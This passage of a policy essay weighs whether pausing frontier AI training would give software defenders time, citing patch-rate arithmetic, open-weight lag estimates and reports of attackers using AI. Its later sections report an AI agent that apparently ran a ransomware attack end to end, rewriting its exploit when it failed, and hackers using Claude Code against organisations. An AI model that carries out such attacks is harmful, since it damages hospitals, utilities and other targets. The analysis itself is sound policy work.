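Some people see delay as a chance for defenders to catch up. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For software, that would mean leaving fewer usable flaws for an attacker with the same model as before.

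Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, originally presented the idea as a more realistic and less authoritarian alternative to preventing the spread of AI capabilities, not as an argument for a pause. Ee and Kraprayoon apply it to restricted access, as in Project Glasswing, where defenders get a new model before attackers do. A training halt would instead give defenders more time before anyone has a model stronger than Mythos Preview. It would not delay attackers from getting a model like Mythos Preview, because the developers of open-weight models could keep catching up.

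How much maintainers gain or lose from a pause depends on m, the number of flaws they fix each month. At 100 fixes a month, they would clear a quarter of the 4,866 flaws in a year. At 300, they would clear about three quarters. At 1,000, they would finish in five months and then start to lose from the pause. So a project that fixes flaws slowly loses little from a pause, but it also gains little from the extra time unless somebody helps it work faster.

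Ee and Kraprayoon stress that this help won't appear by default. They compare restricted access to a lockdown and warn of what happened under China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated when it ended, and a wave of deaths followed. For computer security, they propose choosing which defenders to help first, building tools that fit how a hospital or water utility works, and sending engineers to install them. ARPA-H, DARPA's partner in the AI Cyber Challenge, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one team is building digital copies of hospitals to test them on. Ee and Kraprayoon also acknowledge that buffers delay other benefits of AI, make developers' claims harder to check, and divide organisations into those that have the best models and those that don't.

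Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, assumes that AI-driven attacks double in strength every four months, so a response that is adequate now would be eight times too slow in a year. If so, a pause that stopped this growth for a year would be worth a great deal, but he offers no measurements to support that rate. He also expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts to stay unpatched "for years" because they have nobody to do the work. If he is right, one extra year won't be enough for them.

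Rivals could also shorten the buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag frontier models by about eight months, slightly longer than AISI's estimate of four to seven. If only American companies paused, open-weight developers could match today's best models well before a one-year pause ended, and might then overtake them. Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months, according to Just Security, partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). An American pause would therefore probably slow them too, but might not stop them.

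If a Chinese company did pull ahead and published its model, defenders elsewhere could download it. They would be worse off if a government had a stronger model and kept it secret. In that case, a pause that covered only some countries would hold back those countries' defenders but not that government's hackers. This risk grows with the length of the pause, since a rival would first need time to catch up.

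### Attackers already use today's models

A pause would leave attackers with the tools they are already using. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, though with fairly simple hacking tools and only a handful of successes. In May 2026 Google disclosed the criminals' plan to use a zero-day that let them skip a login check. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, Google thought AI had written the exploit because the code was full of textbook-style comments and gave the flaw a made-up severity score, which are reasonable clues but not proof. Google also found a North Korean military group, APT45, using AI to test thousands of exploits. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said there were "probably many more" AI-discovered zero-days than the one his team had traced.

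Aspen Digital (2026) describes a later case, reported in July by the security firm Sysdig, which considered it the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. When part of the attack failed, the agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that adversaries were using AI "to move faster and more effectively". Aspen Digital concludes that governments should get models and training to defenders instead of restricting access, because attackers can turn to open-weight models that no American company monitors.

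That argument is a stronger objection to taking models away from defenders than to a training halt. But attackers' use of AI limits what a halt can achieve, because they would continue to attack defenders during the year with models that are already good enough to do damage.

These attacks haven't yet clearly increased the number of flaws that attackers exploit. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of CVEs had risen sharply but the number exploited had not grown from year to year. Attackers may be using AI to do the same things faster, or security firms may be missing some of the new attacks. If existing models have changed so little, slightly better ones may also add only modest danger, and a pause would then protect people less than its supporters hope.

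Attackers are most clearly ahead of defenders in speed. Aspen Digital cites a dashboard showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation is under a day. For flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median time to full resolution has risen from 32 days to 43. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is so wide that even faster exploitation would add little exposure. A better model could do more harm by letting attackers exploit flaws they now leave alone because writing the exploit takes too much work.
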